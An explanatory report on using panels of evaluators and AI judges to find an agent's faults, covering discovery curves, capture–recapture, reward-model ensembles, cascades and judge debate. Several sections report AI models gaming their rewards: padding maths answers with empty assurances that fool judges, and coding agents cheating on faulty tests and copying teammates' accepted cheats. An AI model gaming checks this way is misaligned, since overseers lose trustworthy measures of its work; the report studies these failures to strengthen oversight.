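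Using the lowest grade as the overall grade can also rank audits in the wrong order. The internal team with separate components has an overall grade of 1, but in the model it detects more faults of the hardest type than the audit that scores 2 on every scale. Grade 1 covers detection rates from 0% to 51.6%. A company choosing an auditor would therefore learn more from the three separate grades, which Ghanem and Al-Bander want every audit to publish.

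Evidence with the top grade can still be incomplete. If a receiving report has two pages and the system seals only the first, the record is genuine but omits the second page. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification provider that had to exclude 82 public web addresses from its records because its software might have read only part of each. For 74 of them, the software had stopped reading exactly at its size limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state whether the reading finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out.

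## How many evaluators does it take to find an agent's faults?

When evaluators look for an agent's faults, a fault counts as found as soon as one of them reports it, so they can't outvote one another. Adding an evaluator never lowers *coverage*, the share of an agent's faults that at least one evaluator finds. But each new evaluator may also report faults that aren't real, and someone has to check those reports.

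### The discovery curve

Usability researchers look for flaws in software by watching people use it or by asking specialists to inspect it. In the 1990s they worked out how coverage grows with the number of evaluators. Suppose each evaluator finds any given fault with probability λ (lambda), independently of the others. One evaluator misses the fault with probability 1−λ, and all n miss it with probability (1−λ)^n. Therefore:

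**share of faults found = 1 − (1−λ)^n**

*A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) fitted this curve to studies of 11 computer systems and found an average λ of 0.31. If an agent has 100 faults, one evaluator at that rate finds 31 of them, two find 52, five find 84 and ten find 98. *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) based its famous advice on this average: test with no more than five users at a time and run as many small tests as the budget allows. Small tests make sense if the company fixes what each one finds, since the next five users can then look for what is left.

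λ varies widely around the average. When three groups inspected the same telephone banking system, λ was 0.21 for people with no special training, 0.38 for usability specialists and 0.58 for specialists who also knew that kind of system. At those rates, two of the most expert evaluators find 82% of the faults, while five untrained ones find 69%. λ also depends on the system. For a large office package it was only 0.12, so five test users would find 47% of the problems. Fifteen users found 145 problems in that package, and 76 of those were each found by only one user, which suggests that many more remained.

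*Usability testing* (2010) describes a study of shopping websites by Jared Spool and Will Schroeder, in which the first five users found only 35% of the problems. Some serious problems, which stopped people from buying what they wanted, appeared only with the 13th and 15th users.

### Why rare faults take so many evaluators

The formula uses the same λ for every fault, but some faults are much easier to find than others. Suppose half of an agent's 100 faults are common, and each evaluator has a 57% chance of finding any one of them. The other half are rare, with a 5% chance. The average chance is still 31%, so a single evaluator still finds 31 faults on average.

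| Evaluators | Faults found if all are equally easy | Faults found if half are common and half rare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 31 |
| 2 | 52 | 46 |
| 5 | 84 | 61 |
| 10 | 98 | 70 |
| 20 | 100 | 82 |

Five evaluators find nearly all the common faults. After that, each new evaluator mostly reports the same faults again and occasionally adds a rare one, so finding 84 faults takes 23 evaluators instead of five. The cause is the same variation in difficulty that made Eckhardt and Lee's programs fail together. It also makes early results misleading, because a company that estimates λ from its first few evaluators mostly measures how easy the common faults are to find.

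A rare fault can be serious. For example, an agent that pays thieves only when an e-mail contains a certain phrase has a rare but very expensive fault. Nielsen and Landauer cite one study in which test users were much more likely to reveal severe problems than mild ones, and another in which specialists were only slightly more likely to find the severe ones.

### Thirty-two AI judges

*Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (Jung and Na, 2026) measured both scoring and discovery with panels of AI judges. The 32 judges had different personas, such as a physicist, a retired nurse and the chief technology officer of a large company. Each judge held a separate conversation with a chatbot on each of 15 tasks, from online shopping to health questions. The judge kept a diary of the chatbot's strengths and faults, and each conversation also received a score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged GPT-5.4 in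 one set of 480 conversations, and GLM-5 judged DeepSeek V3.2 in another 480.

Because the judges held different conversations, they could find different problems. On a task about a program that kept timing out, an expert persona opened with details of the servers and the hours when the failures clustered. A novice persona said only that there had been timeouts for a while. The chatbot could answer the novice with general advice, but the expert's question tested whether it could diagnose the fault. Across all the tasks, the eight expert personas found problems in 114 categories, and the seven novices found problems in 60.

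The table shows the results for the first pair of models. *Reliability* is how closely another panel of the same size would reproduce the scores, where 1 is perfect. The number of distinct findings comes from Jung and Na's fitted curve, 7.8·N^0.69, where N is the number of judges.

| Judges | Reliability, as reported | Reliability, from the Spearman–Brown formula | Distinct findings, from the fitted curve |
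|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.290 | 0.290 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.621 | 0.620 | 20 |
| 8 | 0.766 | 0.766 | 33 |
| 16 | 0.868 | 0.867 | 53 |
| 32 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 85 |

Going from eight judges to 32 raises reliability from 0.77 to 0.93, while the number of distinct findings grows about 2.6 times. Eight judges could be enough for a company that wants only a stable score, but one that wants a list of faults would still learn a lot from the other 24. All 480 conversations cost $145, so even the largest panel was affordable.

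The third column is a check on the second. Psychologists have used the Spearman–Brown formula for over a century to predict how reliable an average becomes as they add raters. If one judge has reliability r, then n similar judges have:

**reliability of the panel = n·r/(1 + (n−1)·r)**

Starting from 0.290, this formula reproduces every reported figure to within 0.001. It had to, because Jung and Na's statistic calculates every panel's reliability from the same estimates of how much scores vary between tasks, judges and conversations. The column therefore contains one measurement, and the other rows can be calculated from it.

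Jung and Na describe the growth in reliability as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the panel adds the same amount. Their curve fits well, with an R² of 0.974, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But a logarithmic curve fitted to the Spearman–Brown values for their ten panel sizes has the same R², and it would exceed the maximum reliability of 1 at about 35 judges. The "logarithmic law" therefore approximates the Spearman–Brown formula over a limited range and is not a new finding about AI judges.

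The starting value is also uncertain, because it rests on 15 tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.70 for one judge and from 0.42 to 0.92 for eight. A reliable score can still be wrong if the judges share a bias, which Jung and Na acknowledge their analysis can't detect.

### How many of the findings are real and different?

The discovery curve is more informative because no formula fixed its shape in advance. A broad mix of common and rare faults would produce this kind of slow, steady growth. But what the curve counts depends on three other factors.

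Personas matter less than the design suggests. Jung and Na ran a second experiment on all 15 tasks with 32 identical judges that had no persona. Reliability rose from 0.30 to 0.93, almost exactly as before, and the exponent of the discovery curve was 0.67, compared with 0.69 with personas. Much of the growth must therefore come from holding more conversations, each of which goes differently. In a smaller test on three tasks, detailed personas raised the number of observations per conversation from 8.6 to 13.2. One detailed persona used eight times produced 12.8, so most of that gain came from the detailed instructions rather than the variety of characters. These counts include repeated observations, however, and the eight characters may have repeated one another less often.

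Counting distinct findings also requires a rule for merging duplicates. One judge may write that the chatbot ignored an error code, and another that it overlooked technical details. Jung and Na used software that measures how similar two observations are in meaning and groups those above a threshold. At 32 judges, merging removed about three-quarters of the observations. The exponent ranged from 0.62 to 0.76 when they varied the threshold slightly, and from 0.47 to 0.90 over the widest range they tried. Going from eight judges to 32 could multiply the findings by anywhere from 1.9 to 3.5. Jung and Na call their count conservative because the software sometimes merges different faults, but it can also miss duplicates, which raises the count.

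The most serious gap is that nobody had a list of the chatbots' real faults. The findings are complaints in the judges' diaries, and people didn't verify them one by one. An agent has a limited number of real faults, so a count of them must eventually level off, but mistaken complaints can keep accumulating as judges are added. If every judge invents one new complaint, 32 judges add 32 false findings. Some of the steady growth may come from such mistakes, and without a list we can't tell what share of the real faults even the full panel found.

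Jung and Na suggest that small panels find the critical faults and larger ones add the unusual cases, but their figures don't support this very well. If the critical faults come first, the share of findings rated high-impact should fall as a panel grows. It was about 53% at every panel size.

Some evidence suggests that the judges noticed real problems. Jung and Na recruited people to talk to GPT-5.4 about the same tasks and then showed them judges' diaries. Of the 43 people whose results they kept, 41% said the AI judges had found issues they had missed, and 19% said they had found issues the judges had missed. But people may agree with a plausible complaint after reading it, so this is weaker evidence than checking each complaint against a transcript.

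### Estimating how many faults nobody found

Evaluators' lists also contain a clue about the faults missing from all of them. If two evaluators working separately report nearly the same faults, there may be few others to find. If their lists hardly overlap, each has missed a great deal, and both have probably missed more. Ecologists use this reasoning to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The method is called *capture–recapture*, and its simplest formula is:

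**estimated total = faults A found × faults B found ÷ faults both found**

Suppose evaluator A finds 30 faults, evaluator B finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. B found 12 of A's 30, or 40%. If B also found 40% of all the faults, there are about 60 in total, because 24 is 40% of 60. Together the two have found 42 different faults, so about 18 are still missing.

Software engineers began using capture–recapture in 1992 to decide whether a document needed another inspection (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, 2004). Nielsen and Landauer offer an equivalent calculation for usability tests. When they varied the choice of evaluators, the standard deviation of the estimated total number of problems was 21% of the observed total with four evaluators, 9% with six and 5% with ten.

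A stable estimate can still be wrong, because the formula assumes that B is as likely to find a fault that A missed as one that A found. Correlated errors break this assumption. In the earlier example of 50 common and 50 rare faults, two evaluators find 31 each, and on average about 16.4 of these are the same. The formula gives a total of about 59. Since the pair has found 46 different faults, the company would expect 13 more, but 54 remain. The estimate is too low because both lists contain the common faults, and the more the lists overlap, the lower the total the formula gives.

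Jung and Na's curve shows how large this error could be with AI judges. It gives 7.8 distinct findings for one judge and 12.6 for two. Applying Nielsen and Landauer's method to those two numbers would give an estimated total of about 20, but 32 judges reported about 85. Some of the 85 may be mistaken complaints or unmerged duplicates, so the true error may be smaller.

More evaluators allow better methods, including some that let faults differ in difficulty. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the models substantially underestimated the number of faults. No method based on overlap between evaluators' lists can count faults that every evaluator is certain to miss. If three AI judges can't see hidden text in an invoice, their lists will be the same whether or not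 the agent obeys that text.

The estimate can also be too high. If one evaluator checks only quantities and another only bank details, their lists won't overlap, and the formula has no finite answer. Mistaken complaints also raise the estimate because they usually appear on only one list. A company using capture–recapture should therefore give at least some evaluators the same job, verify their findings and merge duplicates before counting the overlap.

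Planting faults is a more direct test. If a company adds 50 faulty invoices to the agent's work and the panel reports 40 of the resulting errors, coverage of that type of fault is about 80%. This estimate doesn't require the evaluators' errors to be independent, but the planted faults must resemble the real ones, which is hardest to achieve for faults nobody has thought of.

### When the agent learns from its evaluators

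A blind spot shared by all the evaluators becomes more dangerous when a company trains the agent on their verdicts. In ordinary testing, it matters only when the agent happens to make a mistake that they all miss. During training, the agent tries many outputs, and if some wording earns high scores without better work, the agent is likely to end up using it, a problem researchers call *reward hacking*.

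Much of the research uses *reward models*, which are AI models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. A company can combine the scores of several reward models in different ways:

- The mean adds the scores and divides by the number of models.
- The minimum takes the lowest score, so that an output has to satisfy every model.
- A penalty for spread takes the mean and subtracts some multiple of the variance, which measures how far the models disagree.

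Suppose three models score three proposals by the invoice agent out of 10. The last column subtracts half the variance.

| Proposal | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Faulty, with a trick that fools one model | 10, 5, 5 | 6.7 | 5 | 3.9 |
| Faulty, with a trick that fools all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

Taking the mean lets a proposal beat the sound one with a trick that works on only one model. Taking the minimum or applying the penalty prevents this, but none of the three rules stops a trick that works on every model.

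Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules on small language models. Groups of five small reward models learned from the choices of a larger one, which stood in for human judgement. They repeated the tests with a quarter of those choices reversed, to imitate disagreements among real annotators. They generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one that the small models scored highest. With the minimum or the penalty, choosing from more answers never made the result worse. With the mean, it eventually did if the training data contained the reversed choices. The gain over a single reward model was about 30% with clean data and 75% with the reversed choices. Groups of four and five did about equally well, and both beat groups of three.

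When Coste and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning instead of picking the best of many answers, the minimum and the penalty reduced reward hacking but didn't end it until they added a second, small penalty for moving too far from the original model. These results may be too favourable, since the larger reward model defined what counted as a good answer. The experiment therefore couldn't detect any flaw that model shared with the five small ones.

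*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. It tested two kinds of groups, each with five reward models. In the first kind, the models shared their initial training on general text and differed only in their later training on preferences. In the second, each model also had its own initial training run, with a different random starting point. The second kind worked better. When its mean score was used to pick the best of many summaries, the chosen summary beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the first kind and 85.3% for a single reward model. The choice of rule for combining the scores made little difference, and the mean was usually at or near the top.

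But some tricks worked on every model in the group. After training for helpfulness, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries roughly doubled in length when the reward was for quality. They became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy, since a summary with few claims contains few errors. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can push a model towards outputs unlike the reward models' training data, where the reward models may all be wrong in the same direction and so not disagree.

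### Results from 2025 and 2026

*UMM-RM* (2025) lists later methods that reduce the computing needed for groups of reward models, such as giving one shared model several scoring components or averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. But a shared base removes the differences in initial training that helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeats their conclusion that, without extra information about unfamiliar outputs, groups of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

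In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics without using the correct answers. The reward was the probability that an AI judge would say "Yes" when asked whether the model's answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost as high as with training on the correct answers. When training continued for much longer, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to fill its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

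Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four judges from different model families, including the model being trained. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again because most of the judges accepted the same empty phrases. The researchers didn't try taking the lowest verdict or penalizing disagreement among the judges, so a stricter rule might have delayed the collapse.

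Giving the judge the correct answers to a few of the questions worked much better than adding three judges. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had answers to 10% of the questions, and declined only slightly when it had answers to 1%. The models were small and the questions had definite answers, so this may not carry over to a strong agent doing open-ended work.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if reward models are right on average and differ only by chance, a model trained on their mean score approaches the best achievable result as the number of reward models, n, grows. The upper bound on the gap between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many reward models. If the reward models share a bias, part of the gap remains however many there are.

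Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. If three judges each give a proposal 9 out of 10, it may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 3 and all three may have overrated it by six points. The scores are identical in both cases, so penalizing disagreement protects only against errors that the judges don't share.

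Afrin and Shihab also calculate how the danger grows with the number of outputs an agent tries. If it produces K candidates and the company keeps the one with the highest average score, that score exceeds the candidate's true quality by, on average, at most:

**√(2·v·ln K)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm and v is the variance of the panel's average error, which depends on the panel's number of effective votes. The limit assumes large errors are about as rare as in a bell curve, and it leaves out any error that is the same for all the candidates. For five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.44, the limit is about 2.0 times one judge's typical error with 32 candidates and 2.8 times with 1,000. With 100 judges, the limit for 1,000 candidates is still about 2.5 times. An agent that tries more candidates can therefore cancel the benefit of a much larger panel.

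In an experiment with real models, Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics questions. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the questions. The table shows how often each rule picked a correct answer.

| Rule | Questions with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| Mean of five judges | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus a penalty for spread | 13 |

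The differences between the mean and the other rules are too small to be meaningful. Averaged over every possible choice of judges, the panel of five did 2.8 percentage points better than single judges, and its scores were less inflated. But under every rule the judges passed over a correct answer on more than 30 questions. The model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so the judges had to pick out a few correct answers among many wrong ones.

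A company that trains its invoice agent on a panel's verdicts therefore needs evidence from outside the panel, such as payments whose correct amounts an accountant has confirmed. It can also keep one evaluator out of training and use it only to test the result, but that evaluator has to differ from the others. Eisenstein and colleagues tested their trained models with two outside evaluators. The evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models detected less reward hacking than the other.

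## Should evaluators see one another's verdicts?

Evaluators that talk to each other can share evidence and correct mistakes, which they can't do if they vote separately. If the clerk counts 90 chairs and tells the AI judge, the judge can reject an invoice that it would have approved from the paperwork alone. If the judge mistakes a delivery date for a quantity, it may notice the error when the clerk asks where the number came from.

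Mistakes can spread too, as when the clerk trusts the AI judge's explanation and doesn't count the chairs. This risk depends largely on whether the evaluators share evidence or only conclusions.

### Judging in turn

Copying can do a lot of damage even when every evaluator reasons correctly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed this with a model in which people choose one after another. Each person has some private evidence and can see what everyone before them chose, but not why.

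Suppose half of a company's invoices are faulty, and each evaluator's own evidence points the right way 70% of the time. The model then works like this:

- The first evaluator follows its own evidence.
- The second gives the same verdict if its evidence agrees with the first verdict. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and it tosses a coin.
- The third follows the first two if they agree, whatever its own evidence suggests. After two approvals, there is a 57% chance that the invoice is sound even if the third evaluator's evidence points to a fault.
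- If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the third evaluator is in the same position as the first.

Once a pair agrees, every later evaluator does best by ignoring its own evidence, so its verdict adds no information. Economists call this an *informational cascade*. The first two evaluators are both right with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 59.5%, and both wrong with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 19.5%. They disagree the other 21% of the time, and the next pair starts over. The table shows what happens to 1,000 invoices.

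| Evaluators so far | Settled on the right verdict | Settled on the wrong verdict | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 595 | 195 | 210 |
| 4 | 720 | 236 | 44 |
| 6 | 746 | 245 | 9 |
| No limit | 753 | 247 | 0 |

A long chain of evaluators ends up with the wrong verdict about 25% of the time. Three evaluators who vote separately are wrong only 22% of the time, and nine are wrong about 10% of the time. Nine approvals in a row from a chain can be weak evidence, because the last seven evaluators may only have followed the first two, and the second may have tossed a coin.

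Sharing evidence prevents this, according to a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021). If every evaluator passes on its evidence as well as its verdict, the ninth can weigh all nine pieces and be right 90% of the time. More detailed verdicts also help, because an evaluator that reports a 55% chance of a fault, instead of just "approve" or "reject", reveals something about its own evidence. Under reasonable assumptions, cascades then don't form. If evaluators broke ties by following their own evidence instead of tossing a coin, they would settle on the wrong verdict less often, about 16% of the time.

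Letting the best evaluator go first can make the group less accurate. Suppose the first is right 71% of the time and the others 70%. The second then always defers to the first, as does everyone after that, and the group is right only 71% of the time instead of 75%. Some courts guard against this by having junior judges vote first. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the ancient Sanhedrin and report that US Navy courts still use a similar order. In a chain of evaluators, the finance manager should likewise speak last.

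Cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. One new document that everyone can see, such as a photograph of a half-empty lorry, may make the next evaluator rely on its own evidence again.

The model assumes that evaluators see only verdicts and know how accurate the others are. AI judges usually give reasons, so a real chain could do better if the reasons contain evidence the next judge can check. But people do copy one another's decisions when the stakes are high. The 2021 review cites research on transplant patients who refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had done so.

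### Averaging one another's opinions

Evaluators who talk for several rounds can change their minds more than once. The usual model of this, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, applies to estimates such as the number of chairs delivered. Each evaluator starts with its own estimate and each round replaces it with a weighted average of the estimates it can see, including its own, using the same weights every time.

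In a star of five evaluators, the four outer members each give half their weight to their own estimate and half to the centre's. The centre gives a fifth of its weight to each of the five estimates, including its own. If the centre first estimates 100 chairs and the others 90, after one round the centre moves to 92 and the others to 95, and after several more they all settle at about 93.8. The simple average of the five first estimates is 92.

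The result is closer to the centre's estimate because the centre has more than a fifth of the influence. Let c be the centre's share of influence on the final estimate, and m the share of each outer member. Another round of averaging must leave these shares unchanged. An outer member's estimate gets half the weight in its own next estimate and a fifth in the centre's, so:

m = m/2 + c/5

This gives m = 0.4c. The five shares add up to 1, so c is about 0.385 and m about 0.154. For larger networks, the shares come from the dominant eigenvector of the weight matrix, as Parks and Alharthi (2026) explain in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*.

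If the evaluators' first estimates have independent errors of the same typical size, the number of effective votes is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

**effective votes = 1/(c² + 4m²)**

After talking, the five evaluators in this star have the equivalent of about 4.1 votes, so they lose almost one. They lose more when the outer evaluators defer more to the central one.

| Weight that outer members give the centre | Centre's influence | Each outer member's influence | Effective votes |
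|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 5.0 |
| 50% | 38% | 15% | 4.1 |
| 80% | 50% | 13% | 3.2 |
| 100% | 56% | 11% | 2.8 |

The weight the central evaluator gives the others also matters. In the table, it weights everyone equally. If it instead keeps 80% of its weight on its own estimate, and the outer evaluators give it 90% of theirs, the five evaluators are worth only 1.5 votes.

Adding outer members doesn't solve the problem. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) proved that a growing group of this kind converges on the truth only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. In a star where the outer members give the centre half their weight, and the centre weights everyone equally, the centre's influence never falls below a third. Such a group can't be worth more than nine votes, even with a thousand members. Golub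 and Jackson also found that how quickly a group agrees is unrelated to whether it reaches the truth, so quick agreement isn't a sign of accuracy.

These calculations assume that all five evaluators are equally accurate. If the one at the centre has counted the chairs and the others are guessing from e-mails, the others should defer to it. Deference does harm when it is based on an evaluator's position in the network rather than on what it knows.

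### Whether sparse networks are more reliable

A company could limit copying by letting each evaluator talk to only one or two others. The philosopher Kevin Zollman tested a similar idea in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). He simulated scientists choosing between an established method and a new one that was slightly better. Scientists who favoured the new method kept trying it and shared the results with their neighbours, but those who gave up on it produced no new evidence about it. Scientists in a ring, who each heard from only two others, were more likely to settle on the better method than scientists who all heard from one another, but they took longer.

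In a fully connected group, a run of unlucky results can lead every scientist to abandon the better method at once, so nobody collects the results that would change their minds. In a ring, those unlucky results spread more slowly, so some scientists are still testing the method when better results arrive. Evaluators could face the same problem when they decide which checks are worth making. Suppose five evaluators phone suppliers to confirm new bank details and share every result. If the first few dozen calls reveal no fraud, all five may stop calling before they reach a fraudulent request.

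*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, tested Zollman's model with a wider range of settings. Sparse networks were more reliable only when learning was difficult. That happened when the two methods were almost equally good, the group was small or each round produced few results. Otherwise, dense networks were about as reliable and reached the answer sooner.

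Zollman's result is therefore a weak reason, in general, to stop evaluators from seeing one another's verdicts. It doesn't apply when they judge a fixed file, because their opinions don't affect what evidence they receive. It applies best to a small team looking for rare faults, where a useful check can seem useless for a long time.

### Debate between AI judges

AI judges may not average opinions or weigh evidence the way evaluators do in these models, so the effect of letting them talk to one another has to be measured. Two studies measured it with judges assessing written work.

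In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare two answers and then debate its verdict with a critic for three rounds. To measure bias, they changed something that shouldn't matter and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. They swapped the order of the answers, padded one, added a claim that most people preferred one, or told the judges to reason through the question first.

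Debate made the verdicts less consistent on all four tests, for all nine pairings of judge and critic. Nearly all of the drop came in the first round. When DeepSeek-V3 judged alone, it gave the same verdict after a swap in 82% of cases on one collection of answers. This fell to 72% after one round with a critic that ran on the same model, and stayed there after two more rounds. When judges instead gave their separate verdicts to another model to decide, consistency typically fell by no more than 2%.

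There are two reasons for caution. First, the critic's instructions encouraged it to disagree, so it attacked sound verdicts as readily as unsound ones. Second, the tests measured consistency, not accuracy, so a debate whose outcome varied at random would score badly even if it were unbiased.

Ma and colleagues also altered how a critic model processes its input so that the order of the answers couldn't influence it. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency when the answers were swapped rose from 79% alone to 83% after three rounds. This supports letting evaluators talk, since the critic didn't have the bias that the judge needed to correct. But on a second collection, Llama 3.3's consistency fell from 82% alone to 79% after three rounds with the same critic. They also cite earlier work in which collaboration reduced some of the judges' biases, including the preference for their own output.

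The second study compared scores with human ratings, so it is better evidence about accuracy. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI judges score 600 Korean essays and 700 article summaries on a scale of 1 to 5. In the main arrangement, a strict judge and a lenient judge scored the work separately, exchanged scores and reasons four times, and then averaged their final scores. The table shows the typical distance from the human score (the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight), averaged over six models.

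| Arrangement | Error on essays | Error on summaries | Average essay score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral judge | 0.644 | 0.682 | 3.35 |
| Two neutral judges who talk | 0.733 | 0.687 | 3.25 |
| Strict and lenient judges who talk | 0.935 | 0.813 | 2.90 |
| The same, with the scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.994 | 2.77 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.884 | 2.73 |

The human raters gave the essays an average score of 3.49. The strict judge largely prevailed over the lenient one, and their agreed scores fell well below the midpoint of the scores the two roles gave on their own. Hiding the scores and sharing only the reasons made the results worse, so the judges weren't simply copying each other's scores.

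The judges' roles caused most of the damage. When both judges had the same neutral instructions, discussion did little harm on summaries and moderate harm on essays. The company would still have paid for several rounds of discussion and received slightly worse scores. Song and colleagues also tried four pairs with a different model in each role, and none beat the best single judge.

Both studies used small or older models, and stronger ones may argue better. A more basic limitation is that the judges all saw the same material, so the experiments tested the risks of discussion without its main benefit, which is sharing new evidence. The results are a good reason not to make judges debate a file they have all read, but not a reason to stop a judge with access to the warehouse database from sharing what it finds.

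### Who speaks first, and who decides

The recent experiments comparing topologies tested decisions other than judging an agent's work, but they can still show how an error spreads. One of them did this by deliberately introducing errors.

*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) asked groups of five AI agents, all running on the same model, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend or would return to hospital. The researchers replaced some agents' answers with a prejudiced one, always "yes" for men and "no" for women, along with a sexist reason. They then counted how many later decisions changed.

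Decisions changed most in chains and cycles. With Qwen3-8B, a small model that tended to follow the prejudice, a planted answer from the second agent in a chain changed 32% of the third agent's decisions. Decisions changed little in fully connected groups, or in a "mesh" where each agent received input from three others, until the researchers replaced four of the five answers. Even then, about 12% of later decisions changed in the fully connected group and 10% in the mesh.

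In the star network, where a planted answer came from mattered more than how many agents gave it. A planted answer from the centre changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions and 22% of the centre's own final decisions. Planted answers from one, two or three outer agents had almost no effect.

Another result suggests that errors are harder to catch after another agent has reworded them. In a cycle, the last agent reports back to the first, which makes the final decision. 14% of final decisions changed when the last agent gave the planted answer, compared with 28% when the planted answer came one step earlier and the last agent passed it on in its own words. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the first agent could recognise and resist open prejudice but not a paraphrase of it. A judge's summary of a supplier's false claim might similarly seem more trustworthy than the claim itself.

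These differences can't be credited to the shape of the network alone, because the order in which agents answered and the way each group reached its verdict also varied. In the fully connected and mesh groups, every agent made a decision before hearing from the others, and a majority vote settled the outcome. In the chain, each agent after the first saw its predecessor's answer before deciding, and the last agent had the final word. In the star, the central agent spoke before any of the outer agents had formed a view. It would have less chance to mislead them if it waited for their answers before giving its own.

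*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading with results from question answering. The researchers combined four small models with five styles of instruction and compared the agents' answers with and without communication. When the agents were arranged in a star, the outer agents answered first and never saw one another's work. The correlation between two agents' successes and failures was only about 0.01 higher in the star than when all the agents worked separately, compared with 0.12 higher in a debate and 0.18 higher in a chain.

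Huang and colleagues also counted how often an agent's answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, compared with a separate run. The table shows two of their five tests, one on school mathematics and one on questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Questions | Arrangement | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Net change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
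| Mathematics | Star | 6.0% | 24.9% | 0.0 |
| Mathematics | Debate | 5.9% | 54.7% | +5.9 |
| Mathematics | Chain | 6.1% | 54.5% | +5.7 |
| Misconceptions | Star | 23.1% | 6.0% | −0.2 |
| Misconceptions | Debate | 25.6% | 11.1% | +3.2 |
| Misconceptions | Chain | 31.7% | 9.5% | +0.6 |

The star serves as a baseline because only its central agent saw other agents' answers, so most of the changes there must be random variation between runs. On mathematics, communication corrected about 30% more of the wrong answers than the star did and made hardly any more of the right ones wrong. An agent that sees a correct calculation can check it. On misconceptions, the chain corrected only 3% more of the wrong answers than the star did and made about 9% more of the right ones wrong. A popular mistake can sound convincing, and there is no calculation to check.

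This suggests that talking helps evaluators most when they can verify what they hear. An evaluator can confirm a claim like "The receiving report lists 90 chairs" much more easily than one like "This supplier seems trustworthy."

Discussion also affects how well agreement predicts that an answer is right. In the chain, the agents often agreed on a misconception, so the share of votes for an answer overstated the chance that it was right. Averaged over the five tests, though, vote shares matched accuracy slightly better after a debate than after separate voting. A company that relies on unanimous verdicts should therefore measure how often they are right under the arrangement it uses.

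Topologies are hard to compare when they use different numbers of agents. In a small case study by Parks and Alharthi, agents had to update a set of values correctly over 12 steps. The chain accumulated almost twice as much error as a star or a mesh, while the star was the most sensitive to a deliberate change in its input. But the chain used one agent at each step, and the others used at least four. The extra agents could account for the difference in accumulated error, because averaging four independent errors halves their typical size.

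The company can have each evaluator record a verdict and the evidence for it before seeing anyone else's, and keep the first verdicts on record after the discussion. This precaution fits both the theory and these experiments. The company can then fall back on the separate votes and see who changed their mind and why. Chataigner and colleagues also suggest that evaluators decide independently before any exchange, although they didn't test that change on its own.

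### Cheating that spreads between agents

Evaluators can copy one another's bad habits as well as their wrong verdicts. This is a particular concern when AI agents check their peers' work, because each agent sees what the others do and what they get away with.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that write software, not agents that evaluate it. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that returns the wrong answer the test expects. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

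Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

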